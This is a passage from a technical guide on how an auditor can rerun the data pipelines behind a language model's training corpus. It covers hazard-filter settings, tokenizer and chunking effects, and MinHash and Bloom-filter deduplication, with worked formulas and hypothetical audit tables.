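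Wikipedia avoids most of these problems by publishing dated snapshots. Yılmaz and colleagues tested part of their system on the snapshot labelled 20231101.tr, which contains the Turkish text as of 1 November 2023 and isn't affected by later edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps only recent snapshots on its main download server, so an auditor may have to find an older one on a mirror.

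A snapshot's date is enough only if the pipeline took everything from that snapshot. Amiri and colleagues fixed their chemistry corpus to the 31 December 2024 release of a database of scientific papers, but they also looked up each paper's licence through three online services. Results from those services can change, so the team archived the licence data as well. If a hazard-filtering pipeline looks anything up while it runs, such as a list of banned websites, that data needs to be archived too.

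If nobody saved a copy of the raw documents, even a careful reconstruction can produce a different corpus. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, rebuilt a training dataset that an earlier technical report had described but not released. They tracked down its 34 public sources but replaced its outdated web-crawl portion with newer, better text. That was sensible for training a search model, but an auditor who did the same would be testing the filter on different documents.

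### When the developer has to delete text

An auditor would like the developer to keep every raw document. Sourty and colleagues did this for quality filters, keeping all 1.4 billion pairs of texts and recording each filter's result beside them so that anyone could later apply a different threshold without collecting the data again.

Publishing a hazard-filtered corpus with its classifier scores would be reckless. Most of the removed documents were already public, but they were scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and readers could use the scores to find the most hazardous ones. The developer can prevent this by keeping the raw corpus unsorted and storing the filtering decisions separately under tighter access. The auditor needs those decisions for the comparison but doesn't need to publish them.

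The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The right has exceptions, including for data that the law requires a company to keep, but a voluntary audit may not qualify for one. A developer who receives a valid request can't refuse it just because keeping the text would make a rerun easier.

The developer can reduce the damage from deletion by arranging the rerun beforehand and having the auditor sign the result. A government body permitted to hold pathogen material could keep a sealed copy of it. If the text came from Common Crawl, the developer can sometimes delete its own copy and keep only the file name, offset and length, although a pointer to someone's personal information may fall under the same erasure request.

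### What a hash can prove after deletion

If the developer deletes a document but keeps its SHA-256 hash, the auditor can check a possible copy from the Wayback Machine or another dataset by hashing it and comparing the two values. A match shows, for all practical purposes, that the texts are identical. If the hashes differ, the copy may still contain the same words with different spacing.

The auditor cannot run the filter on a document's hash, because the blocklist and the classifier both work on text, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. A saved score doesn't solve this. An entry that reads "kept, 0.004" beside the hash is the developer's claim about the deleted document, which the auditor cannot check.

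If the developer mixed a secret random value into the hash, the auditor needs that value too, so the developer must keep it when deleting the document.

The auditor can also use hashes to search for known hazardous papers. The auditor extracts each paper's text with the pipeline's own program, hashes it, and looks for the hash in the manifest of the filtered corpus. A match shows that the manifest lists the paper as kept, even if the developer has since deleted the paper. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the paper is absent, since the corpus may contain a slightly different version.

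The developer's filtered corpus can often supply the missing text, because it should still contain every document the pipeline kept, even if the raw copy is gone. If a document's hash matches its entry in the raw manifest, the auditor has recovered the raw document and can run both hazard filters on it. This method doesn't recover documents that the filter removed and the developer then deleted, or documents that the filter kept but the developer later deleted from both the raw and filtered corpora.

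### Counting documents that nobody can recover

Counting a lost document as extra is too harsh if its text disappeared after an honest original run. If the raw manifest, committed before the loss, lists the document's hash, the auditor should move the document to a separate untested group. Otherwise, it still counts as extra.

Let N be the number of documents in the audit, U the number that are untested, and m the number of mismatches among the rest. In the best case, the two runs would have agreed on every untested document. In the worst case, they would have disagreed on all of them. The true mismatch rate therefore lies between two limits:

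m/N ≤ mismatch rate ≤ (m + U)/N

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000,000 documents, the auditor recovers 980,000 and finds 10 extra and 40 missing documents among them. Of the other 20,000, the developer's manifests list 18,000 as removed by the filter and 2,000 as kept but later deleted after publishers complained.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra documents | 10 (0.001%) | 2,010 (0.201%) |
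| Missing documents | 40 (0.004%) | 18,040 (1.804%) |
| All mismatches | 50 (0.005%) | 20,050 (2.005%) |

The split matters because lost documents in the two groups can hide different errors. A lost document that the developer kept might have been one the filter should have removed. For a lost document that the developer removed, the only possible error is a missing document, which is less serious. Deleting hazardous text after the filter has removed it therefore weakens the audit less than the overall 2% suggests. Deleting documents that the model may have trained on weakens it much more, even if far fewer are deleted.

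Dividing 50 by 980,000 gives a mismatch rate of 0.0051%, but this leaves out the untested group and so assumes that the lost documents resemble the others. They often won't, because takedowns tend to remove whole sources at once. A dishonest developer could also choose to lose the documents that would fail, but would gain nothing by doing so under the worst-case limit.

A larger sample doesn't solve this. If a share u of the documents is untested, and the auditor finds no mismatches in a random sample of n recovered documents, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about

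u + (1 − u) × 3/n

If 2% of the documents are untested, the upper limit stays above 2% no matter how many documents the auditor scores. After a reasonably large sample, the auditor's time is better spent searching for the missing texts.

These limits apply only to the two hazard filters. In deduplication, a lost document could have determined which of its near-duplicates the original run kept, so losing it can also change the result for documents the auditor still has.

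## Rebuilding the software and settings

Once the auditor has the raw documents, they need the program that filtered them and every setting that affected its output. The developer will have written down some settings, such as the classifier's threshold, but may not have recorded the others because they came from whichever version of a library was installed at the time.

### Settings that change which documents survive

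Extraction programs differ in which parts of a web page they keep as the main text. Trafilatura, a widely used one, includes readers' comments unless the user switches them off. Suppose a news report contains one blocklist term and a comment below it contains another. If the comments are included, the page has two terms and goes to the classifier; otherwise it has one and stays in the corpus unexamined. An auditor of the Deep Ignorance pipeline can skip extraction, because Zyphra's release already contains extracted text.

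Many pipelines also check each page's language. Sourty and colleagues use fastText, a small text classifier, and require at least 50% confidence. Its language-detection model comes in full and compressed versions whose scores differ slightly, so a page that mixes English with Latin species names could pass with one version and fail with the other. Results from langdetect, which Google researchers used to build the C4 web corpus, are harder to reproduce. According to its documentation, a short or ambiguous text can get a different result each time unless the user fixes the random seed.

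The blocklist search compares characters, so the auditor has to know how the pipeline prepared both the documents and the terms. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms, all in lower case. If the search didn't also lower-case the documents, it would miss "Phlebovirus" at the start of a sentence.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write what looks like the same text. Normalisation converts them to one form. The printed sample includes "opaltm 7-color manual ihc kit", a laboratory product, and the "tm" was almost certainly a trademark sign. NFKC normalisation turns "Opal™" into "OpalTM", which becomes "opaltm" in lower case. If the pipeline didn't normalise the documents in the same way, the term wouldn't match pages that write the product's name with the ™ sign.

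Another term in the sample, "human papilloma virus–associated squamous cell carcinoma", has an en dash after "virus". NFKC doesn't change en dashes, so the term wouldn't match a page with an ordinary hyphen there. The auditor shouldn't copy terms from the paper, because typesetting software can change dashes and apostrophes, and only the original file shows which characters the program searched for.

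A pipeline may cut off the text the classifier reads after a maximum number of tokens. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, if the code turns on truncation without setting a limit, the tokenizer uses the limit saved in its settings. Suppose the developer's saved tokenizer had a limit of 512 tokens, and the auditor downloads the standard ModernBERT tokenizer, which has a limit of 8,192. In the rerun, the classifier could then read sixteen times as much of a long document, including a hazardous methods section that the original run never scored.

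Splitting a document into chunks avoids the cut-off, but the chunk length then affects the scores. A paragraph on growing a virus may strongly affect the score of a 512-token chunk but have little effect on the score of a chunk that also contains 8,000 tokens of travel writing.

The published compute figures give a rough estimate of the number of chunks. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and ModernBERT-Large has about 395 million parameters. The 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations that O'Brien and colleagues report for the pretraining set would therefore cover about 88 billion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per escalated document. A document of that length fits in one chunk of 8,192 tokens but needs five chunks of 512.

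Library defaults can also change without any edit to the pipeline's code. Some pipelines split a document into chunks of tokens, turn each chunk back into text, and tokenise it again for the classifier. Older versions of Transformers often removed the spaces before punctuation when they turned tokens back into text. In 2024 Hugging Face began warning users that this default would change in version 4.45. If the developer had never set the option, the classifier could receive slightly different text after an upgrade.

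A change that stops the program is much less dangerous. Version 4.0 of Hugging Face's Datasets library dropped support for the loading scripts that many older datasets relied on. An auditor who tries to load one gets an error and knows to install an older version.

### How a tokenizer change can flip a decision

A hypothetical document contains a 60-token passage about making a pathogen. The pipeline splits the document into 512-token chunks with no overlap and removes it if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The developer's older tokenizer encodes each run of spaces in the document's tables as one token. The auditor's newer version uses several, which adds 30 tokens before the passage.

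| | Original run, older tokenizer | Rerun, newer tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the passage | Tokens 483–542 | Tokens 513–572 |
| Chunk 1 (tokens 1–512) | First half of the passage, score 0.0090 | None of the passage, score 0.0020 |
| Chunk 2 (tokens 513–1,024) | Second half of the passage, score 0.0085 | Whole passage, score 0.0140 |
| Highest score | 0.0090 | 0.0140 |
| Decision | Keep | Remove |

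The text and the classifier's weights are the same in both runs. In the original run, the chunk boundary split the passage, and neither half scored high enough for removal. In the rerun, the whole passage falls in the second chunk, so the pipeline removes the document. The auditor then finds a document containing hazardous text in the original output but not in the rerun's, and could easily conclude that the developer had put it back.

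Overlapping chunks make this less likely. If neighbouring chunks share *v* tokens, any passage of up to *v* + 1 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, so an overlap of 59 tokens would be enough here. The score could still change a little because the surrounding text would differ.

The token limit for each chunk may include the marker tokens that the tokenizer adds at the start and end. A 512-token chunk then holds only 510 tokens of text. An auditor who gets this wrong moves the first chunk boundary by two tokens, the second by four, and so on.

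### What the Deep Ignorance paper leaves open

An auditor couldn't rerun the Deep Ignorance filter from the paper alone, because the paper is inconsistent about how many blocklist terms send a document to the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues usually write "two or more", but elsewhere they write that the pipeline takes no further action on documents without "more than two", which would make the cutoff three. Their diagram suggests a cutoff of one, because it shows the pipeline escalating a sentence whose only apparent term is "pathogens".

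The first two versions appear in both the preprint that O'Brien and colleagues posted in August 2025 and the paper published at ICLR 2026. "Two or more" is probably correct, since it appears several times in the paper and in the team's blog post. Even there, O'Brien and colleagues write first that the pipeline rejects these documents and then that it escalates them, and each statement is true of a different filter.

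The paper also doesn't specify how to count terms. A page that repeats "coronaviruses" ten times counts as one term or ten, depending on whether the program counts distinct terms or every occurrence. If the program searches for strings inside longer words, "betacoronaviruses" also matches.

The 100,000-document discrepancy in the annealing table also appears in both versions. O'Brien and colleagues' public Hugging Face collection lists the annealing set at 89 million rows, which fits either total. The discrepancy looks like a typing error because it is a round number, but the table could also be missing a small source.

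The paper gives the classifier's threshold and training settings, but not the chunk length, overlap or numerical precision used for scoring. The team trained the classifier in FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits, but may have run it in a 16-bit format to save time. The auditor should look for the missing values in the released filtering code and confirm which commit (saved version of the code) the team used for the original run.

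If the code doesn't set the precision, the library version may determine it. Transformers loaded models in 32-bit precision by default until version 5, which uses the precision of the saved weights instead. So the same script could score documents in 32-bit precision before an upgrade and in 16-bit precision afterwards.

If the code doesn't show which cutoff was used, the auditor can test which version of the cutoff flags 8.42% of the pretraining documents in the public unfiltered corpora. This is a reasonable last resort, but the auditor can't then cite the matching rate as evidence for the developer's account. With several unknown settings to adjust, a wrong combination could also produce the right percentage.

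### Corpora rebuilt from published descriptions

Several teams have rebuilt well-known corpora from their published descriptions. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and reported that it had slightly more than 8 million documents. Two researchers then built a public imitation, OpenWebText, which Deas and colleagues list at 8 million documents. The counts are close, but outsiders can't tell how many documents the two corpora share because OpenAI didn't release WebText.

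The company Together worked from a more detailed description when it built RedPajama, its reconstruction of Meta's LLaMA data. It published the size of each part in billions of tokens, beside an estimate for Meta's original.

| Source | LLaMA (estimate) | RedPajama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 852 | 878 | +3% |
| C4 | 190 | 175 | −8% |
| GitHub | 100 | 59 | −41% |
| Books | 25 | 26 | +4% |
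| Scientific preprints | 33 | 28 | −15% |
| Wikipedia | 25 | 24 | −4% |
| StackExchange | 27 | 20 | −26% |
| Total | 1,252 | 1,210 | −3% |

The totals differ by only 3%, but the GitHub portion is 41% smaller. The Common Crawl portions are close in size because Together adjusted its quality filters to get roughly as many tokens as Meta, but many of Together's pages came from crawls that Meta hadn't used. Meta said it used five crawls from 2017 to 2020, without naming them, while Together used five from 2019 to 2023.

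Sourty and colleagues did something similar with their rebuilt search dataset. They tried several thresholds for a relevance score and chose 3.0 because it brought their data closest to the original mixture. For the web-crawl portion, they instead kept roughly the top third of pairs by score. Adding documents to the corpus can push others out of the top third, so the developer should record the actual score at the cutoff as well as the percentage.

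Their pipeline also shows how much detail a short description can omit. It has more than 30 filters with different settings for each source, and the share of text kept ranges from about 49% for news headlines to 97% for scientific abstracts. An auditor who applied one source's settings to the whole corpus would get a very different result.

Google published the code for C4, which makes it easier to repeat, but the auditor also needs the right version of the list of obscene words that C4 uses. The list comes from a public GitHub project, and the project's contributors can edit it. Deas and colleagues count 365 million documents in C4 and 395 million in the variant made without the list, so leaving it out would add 30 million documents, or about 8%.

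### What to regenerate and what to archive

The auditor can safely regenerate anything that a program always produces from the same input, such as lower-cased text, blocklist matches and chunk boundaries, provided the software versions are the same. The developer should archive anything that came from a language model, a training run or an online service.

The Deep Ignorance blocklist belongs in the archive because regenerating it may produce a different list. It depends on many thousands of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, which generates each answer one token at a time, usually with some randomness. Even without deliberate randomness, rounding differences between GPUs can change the next token when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

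One changed answer can affect many documents. If the second attempt dropped "bioinformatics", every page with that word and only one other listed term would fall below a cutoff of two, and the pipeline would keep those pages without scoring them.

The instructions for building the blocklist are also incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues give the number of papers they used as 24,453 in the main text and 15,231 in the appendix. The smaller number is the training portion, which makes sense because terms from the test papers would have inflated the blocklist's test results. But the training, validation and test portions add up to only 20,119 papers, which leaves 4,334 unexplained. Only registered users can access the papers.

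The rule for dropping common biology terms is unclear too. The team divided each term's frequency in proxy papers by its frequency in general biology papers and kept terms with a ratio of at least 0.4. They conclude that proxy papers account for at least 40% of each kept term's occurrences, but the ratio doesn't guarantee that. A term found in 40 proxy papers and 100 general ones has a ratio of 0.4, yet only 29% of the papers containing it are proxy papers. An auditor who required a 40% share would therefore drop a term that the ratio rule keeps.

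Retraining the classifier wouldn't reproduce the original. The random seed, 42, fixes choices such as the order of the training documents, as long as the software uses the seed in the same way. But it doesn't fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and a different order can slightly change the rounding. Training updates the weights about 3,100 times, each starting from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

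The number of GPUs also matters. The team processed 4 documents at a time on each device and combined 16 of these groups per update, which gives their total batch of 64 documents only on a single GPU. With the same settings on eight GPUs, each batch would contain 512 documents, and training would make only about 390 updates.

The classifier's training data depended on other models too. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, guided by examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had escalated. A regenerated blocklist would escalate different documents, so the classifier would learn from different examples.

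The threshold should stay at its recorded value too, because a retrained classifier tuned to the same 5% removal rate could remove different documents.

The Hugging Face collection lists both unfiltered corpora and the trained models, but not the filtered corpora, the blocklist or the classifier. The auditor should check the code repository for the blocklist and classifier, and ask the team for anything missing. A developer planning for an audit should save all of these together, along with the original model outputs used to compile the blocklist.

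### Containers, lock files and pinned models

A container packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system, so it runs in nearly the same environment on another machine. A lock file lists the exact version of every software package, including packages that other packages depend on, and usually a hash for each one. Without a lock file, even a careful installation can end up with different versions from the original. For example, a developer might require "Transformers 4.48 or later" because 4.48 was the first release to support ModernBERT. An auditor who follows that instruction today could get version 5, which has a different default precision.

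A container's publisher can also attach the label "latest", or even an existing version number, to a new image, so the developer should record the image's digest, a hash of its contents. Similarly, a request for a model on Hugging Face normally returns the newest files. As with datasets, the auditor can pin a particular revision of the tokenizer and the weights, but the developer should still save the files in case the owner deletes the repository.

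A container doesn't include the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine, and the auditor may not have the same processors or GPUs. Different hardware can slightly change the classifier's scores, and old software may not run on new hardware. For example, releases of PyTorch, the library most of these models run on, from before 2025 don't support Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. An auditor who had only those GPUs would need a newer version of PyTorch and would no longer be using the original environment.

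A container can't preserve a remote service. If a pipeline sends text to a company's model over the internet, the company can change or retire that model. Anthropic has already retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example. The developer therefore has to save every response. An auditor can use the saved responses but can't check that the model produced them. A hazard filter is much easier to audit if it runs entirely on local files, as the Deep Ignorance filter did.

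The developer should also save a small test set with the expected result of each step. A thousand documents would be enough if they included long papers, texts with Greek letters or unusual dashes, and documents that score close to the threshold. For each document, the developer would save the normalised text, the matched terms, the token numbers, the chunk boundaries and the classifier's scores. The auditor can run the pipeline on this set before running it on the full corpus. If the chunk boundaries differ from the saved ones, for example, the auditor can fix the tokenizer or the chunk settings before using thousands of GPU-hours on the wrong configuration.

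## Repeating the deduplication

Once the auditor has the documents and software, they can start the rerun, which includes deduplication unless the raw corpus is already deduplicated, as Zyphra's release was. Deduplication is harder to repeat than the blocklist because its result can depend on file order and random numbers, as well as on which documents are present.

### Exact copies

The simplest method removes only identical texts. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes a program that reads the documents in sequence, stores the hash of each text, and removes any document whose hash is already stored. Every run removes the same number of copies. The order of the files determines which copy stays, but both hazard filters give the same result for any copy because the text is identical. The copies' addresses and crawl dates can differ, so an auditor who matches documents by identifier will see a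 mismatch that disappears when they match by content hash.

Exact matching misses copies with small differences. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares it with MinHash, the usual method for finding near-duplicates, on 13,197 prompts that people typed to a chatbot. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash flagged 31.32%. The gap was smaller for web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper on the DCLM corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on the same 76 billion tokens. Exact matching removed 13% of the text and MinHash removed 18%.

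### MinHash step by step

Most systems for finding near-duplicates combine MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, according to *FOLD* (2026). The program works in six steps:

1. It splits each document into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. With n = 5, words 1 to 5 form the first n-gram and words 2 to 6 the second. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either (their Jaccard similarity).
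2. A hash function turns every n-gram into a random-looking number, and the program keeps the lowest number for each document. Two documents get the same lowest number when the lowest-numbered n-gram of both texts combined is one they share. The probability of that is *s*.
3. The program repeats this with many hash functions. The resulting list of lowest numbers is the document's signature.
4. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two documents that agree on every number in at least one band become a candidate pair. The program finds these pairs by grouping identical bands, so it never has to compare every document with every other.
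5. It joins the pairs into clusters. If X pairs with Z and Y pairs with Z, all three belong to one cluster, even if X and Y never paired.
6. It keeps one document from each cluster and removes the rest.

Small edits quickly lower the similarity of short texts. A 100-word text with no repeated phrases has 96 five-word n-grams, and changing one word in the middle replaces five of them. The two versions share 91 of 101 n-grams, so their similarity is 0.90. Three scattered changes lower it to 0.73.

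The probability that two documents agree on a whole band is *s* multiplied by itself *r* times, or sʳ. They fail to agree on that band with probability 1 − sʳ, and on all *b* bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The probability that they become a candidate pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), on a web corpus from the company Hugging Face, uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, and Yılmaz and colleagues used the same setting for their Turkish corpus. If two runs draw their hash functions independently, the probability that only one of them finds a given pair is 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a single run finds it.

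| Similarity | Chance that one run finds the pair | Chance that two independent runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 99.96% | 0.08% |

At a similarity of 0.75, the two runs classify 35% of pairs differently, even though both follow the published settings. The differences affect a smaller share of the whole corpus, because many documents have no near-duplicate and many copies have a similarity well above 0.75. A missed pair also makes no difference if a third document links the two.

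More hash functions narrow the uncertain range. RefinedWeb, another web corpus, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, according to Li and colleagues. Two independent runs with that setting would disagree about only 1% of pairs at a similarity of 0.80, compared with 14% in the table. Li and colleagues found that this setting required too much computation, so they approximated it with 93 bands of 15.

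The auditor can remove the disagreement by using the same seed, hash code and input text as the original run. Every signature and candidate pair will then be the same, regardless of file order. Datatrove, the library Hugging Face used for FineWeb, has a seed setting that defaults to 1. Matching the seed isn't enough, because a different hash function gives different signatures from the same seed. Python's built-in hash function can easily cause a mismatch, because by default it gives the same string a new value each time the program starts.

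### Settings that are easy to misread

Three papers define "n-grams" differently. FineWeb uses runs of five English words, while *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses runs of GPT-2 tokens. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), who merged several existing web corpora in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used runs of five characters. With five-character n-grams, the 100-word text with one changed word would have a similarity of about 0.97 to the original, compared with 0.90 for five-word n-grams.

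Papers also differ in what the letters in the formula mean. The RefinedWeb paper and *MegaMath* (2025), which covers a corpus of mathematical text, use *b* for the number of hashes in a band and *r* for the number of bands, the reverse of the formula above. MegaMath's "r = 11, b = 10" means 11 bands of 10 hashes, which finds 47% of pairs at a similarity of 0.75. An auditor who swapped the letters would use 10 bands of 11 and find 35%.

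Secondhand descriptions can be wrong too. Li and colleagues list FineWeb's setting as 14 bands of 9 hashes, but the FineWeb paper gives 14 bands of 8. Using 9 hashes per band instead of 8 would lower the chance of finding a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.75 from 77% to 66%.

Some pipelines check each candidate pair before they accept it. Alrashed and Orabona estimate the similarity from the share of matching numbers in the two signatures and require at least 0.8. With 112 hashes, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so two runs with different seeds can still disagree about pairs near the limit. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline that calculates the exact Jaccard similarity instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that uses edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts.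 Both checks always give the same result for a given pair, so different seeds can only change which pairs are checked.

### Which copy survives

FineWeb keeps one "randomly chosen" document per cluster, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a Portuguese corpus, also describes random choice as datatrove's default. The auditor should check in the code how the program chooses. If it draws a random number, the auditor needs the seed. Some programs instead keep whichever document is at the head of the cluster after the pairs are joined, so the same pairs in the same order leave the same document.

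To make deduplication reproducible, Alrashed and Orabona keep the duplicate that the program read first. This works only if the rerun reads the files in the original order, so the developer should save an ordered list of the files. The Beam pipeline instead ranks documents by source and then by quality, with fixed rules for ties, so an auditor needs the source ranking and the quality scores to repeat it.

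The auditor also has to know which documents the program compared with each other. The FineWeb team first deduplicated 96 crawls against one another, starting with the newest, and had 4 trillion tokens left. When the team deduplicated each crawl separately with the same settings, 20 trillion tokens remained. Yılmaz and colleagues deduplicated each month by itself and then against everything collected so far, so the order of the months determined which copies stayed. The Nordic Pile team processed each language separately, so changing a page's language label can separate it from its duplicates.

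### Bloom filters

DCLM instead used a Bloom filter, which is a compact record of the n-grams a program has already processed, stored as a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program calculates *k* hashes, which give *k* positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks whether all *k* of its bits are 1. An n-gram that was added always passes this check. A new one can also pass if other n-grams have already set all its bits, which is a false positive.

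For a chosen false-positive rate ε, the best number of hashes is

k = −ln ε / ln 2

At ε = 0.01, the filter needs about 7 hashes and 10 bits per n-gram. Li and colleagues estimate that practically eliminating false positives in a corpus of a trillion tokens would take 6.5 terabytes of memory. The same formula gives about 1.1 terabytes for a false-positive rate of 0.01.

Their program goes through each document paragraph by paragraph and looks up every run of 13 tokens (an n-gram) in the filter. It leaves paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens alone. If more than 80% of a paragraph's n-grams are already in the filter, it deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the new n-grams to the filter. If more than 80% of the whole document's n-grams were already in the filter, it removes the document.

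This makes the order of the documents much more important than in MinHash, where order affects only which duplicate is kept. Suppose X and Y are long articles, and Z is a short digest made of one paragraph from each. Each copied paragraph contains one blocklist term, the rest of the text contains none, and a document needs two terms to be sent to the classifier.

| Reading order | Article X | Article Y | Digest Z |
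|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Complete, one term, kept | Complete, one term, kept | Removed as a duplicate |
| Z, X, Y | Loses its paragraph, no terms, kept | Loses its paragraph, no terms, kept | Complete, two terms, escalated |

The order of the three files changed the text of two documents and determined whether the third reached the classifier. MinHash would treat all three as separate documents in either order, because Z isn't similar enough to X or Y. As Li and colleagues explain, MinHash compares one document with another, while their Bloom filter compares each document with everything before it.

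False positives rarely change whether a document is removed. If 60 of a document's 100 n-grams are already in the filter, Li and colleagues put the probability of a wrongful removal below one in 100 million. But if exactly 80 are in the filter, the document is at the 80% limit and one false positive among the other 20 is enough to remove it. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, the probability of that is 18%. Different hash seeds produce different false positives, so one run can remove such a document and another keep it. In a test on 75 billion tokens, the share of text removed was 20.47% at false-positive rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. That suggests few documents are so close to the limit, although the runs could have removed different paragraphs and still reached the same total.

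Parallel workers add another source of randomness when they share one filter. The faster worker's document enters the filter first, and the workers' speeds vary with disk and network traffic. If two workers look up the same paragraph before either has added it, both copies can survive. Saving the seeds doesn't control this timing, but the developer can remove its effect by giving each worker its own filter and a fixed, ordered list of files.

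Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts, or shards, misses copies that are in different shards. Li and colleagues split DCLM into 100 shards, and when they later ran MinHash on the whole finished corpus, they found it would have removed 85% of the 3.2 billion documents. Larger shards also lose a larger share of their tokens. In their tests on single shards, the program removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 129 million documents and 46% from one of 643 million. An auditor with a bigger computer should therefore not use fewer, larger shards.

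*LSHBloom* (2024) stores each band of the MinHash signatures in its own Bloom filter. This saves memory, but the filters add false positives, so the auditor needs their sizes and seeds as well as the MinHash settings.

### What the published pipelines fix

The table lists what an auditor would need to repeat five pipelines. Dolma, an older open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, used a Bloom filter to remove exact copies, and DCLM's program builds on that approach.

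| Pipeline | Method | Survivor | Needed for a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Bloom filter in 100 shards | Earlier text in the shard | Hash seeds, file order, contents of each shard, worker setup |
| Dolma | Bloom filter for exact copies | Earlier copy | Hash seeds, file order, worker setup |
| FineWeb | MinHash, each crawl separately | Random | Hash seed and code, survivor rule |
| Olmo 3 | Exact matching, MinHash in 32 shards, then removal of repeated passages | Arbitrary copy in the exact stage | Hash seeds, file order, contents of each shard |
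| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | MinHash across all sources | First document read | Hash seed and code, file order |

Even the published shard counts can be unclear. Li and colleagues write that RefinedWeb used 100 shards, but they infer a single shard in their results table, presumably because MinHash found no remaining duplicates in the released version. Their own imitation of the RefinedWeb pipeline used 16 shards, and 45% of the documents in its output were still duplicates by the same test.

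No published study seems to measure how much two runs of the same deduplication differ. *SEDD* (2025) compares the duplicates that several MinHash programs find with matched settings, but this measures differences between programs rather than between runs. The 35% figure above is a calculation, so an auditor who wants to know the effect on a particular corpus has to run the program twice.

### Swaps, splits and lost documents

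Two runs can differ in three ways. The mildest is a swap, in which both runs find the same cluster of duplicates but keep different copies. The two corpora then contain nearly the same text, but comparing them by identifier shows one extra document and one missing document.

Clusters can also split or merge. In the six steps above, X and Y belong to the same cluster only because each pairs with Z. If the rerun misses the pair Y–Z, Y is no longer in the cluster and survives, so the rerun keeps two documents where the original run kept one. In the Portuguese corpus this would also change how often the text appears in training, because the team gives each survivor a training weight that depends on the size of its cluster.

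Finally, a document may be missing from the raw corpus. If the original run kept that document, the rerun keeps another copy instead. If the missing document is Z, nothing links X and Y, so both survive and the output changes even though the original run had removed Z. With MinHash, the change affects only that cluster. With a Bloom filter it can spread, because later documents keep paragraphs they would otherwise have lost, and the n-grams in those paragraphs then count as duplicates when they appear in still later documents.

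### When a swapped copy affects the hazard filter

Most swaps are harmless, but a small difference between two copies can change the blocklist's result, as the earlier five-document example showed. Suppose a 1,000-word news article contains one listed term, and another site's copy adds 50 words of related headlines that include a second. The two copies have a similarity of about 0.95, so MinHash will almost always put them in one cluster.

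Under the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, which has a cutoff of two terms, the article stays in the corpus if deduplication keeps the plain copy. If deduplication keeps the copy with the headlines instead, the blocklist removes that copy and no version of the article remains.

Filtering before deduplication avoids this. In both runs, the blocklist removes the copy with the headlines, leaving only the plain copy for deduplication to keep. The *Olmo 3* report notes that its early quality filters can run in any order with the same result, but the order of a hazard filter and deduplication can change the result. Among published pipelines, FineWeb deduplicates between two sets of quality filters, while Yılmaz and colleagues deduplicate last.

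Filtering first takes more compute, because the filter has to process every copy. Deduplication reduced Alrashed and Orabona's Arabic collection from 283.4 million documents to 178.9 million, so a filter placed before it would have had 58% more documents to process. Filtering first also gives hazardous text more chances to get through. If the web holds twenty slightly different copies of a paper and the filter misses one, that copy stays in the corpus. Deduplicating first leaves only one copy for the filter to catch.

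A stricter rule would remove the whole cluster if any copy fails the hazard filter. It would then no longer matter which copy deduplication keeps, though it could still matter if a cluster were split. The developer would need to keep all copies until after filtering. The Portuguese team's version of datatrove allows this by labelling each document with the number and size of its cluster instead of deleting the duplicates.

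### Testing the stage

The best test is to rerun the deduplication with the logged seeds, file order and shards. The auditor should first compare the signatures of a few hundred documents with the saved ones, because a wrong seed or tokenizer changes nearly all of them and shows up within minutes. If the signatures match, the auditor can then compare the candidate pairs, the clusters and the documents kept.

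If the developer didn't save the seeds, an exact replay may be impossible, but the auditor can still check the removals. For each removed document, the developer names the document it was paired with, and the auditor calculates their actual similarity. The auditor can use the formula to assess copies that the original run kept. At a similarity of 0.90, a pipeline with 14 bands of 8 misses about 4 pairs in 10,000. If many pairs this similar remain within the same shard of the developer's corpus, especially if they deal with one subject, chance is a poor explanation.

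The auditor can't judge a document apart from its cluster, so any sample should consist of whole clusters. The auditor should pick these at random from a list of clusters, because picking documents at random would choose a cluster of 1,000 copies a thousand times as often as a document with no duplicates. The earlier rule for sample sizes then applies to clusters rather than documents. The developer's list may omit members of a cluster, so the auditor should also search the signatures of the entire raw corpus for documents that belong with the sampled ones.

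To compare the two outputs, the auditor links any documents that either run put in the same cluster, and then looks at what each run kept from each linked group. In a hypothetical audit, the results might be:

| What happened | Cases | Extra documents | Missing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runs kept different copies | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
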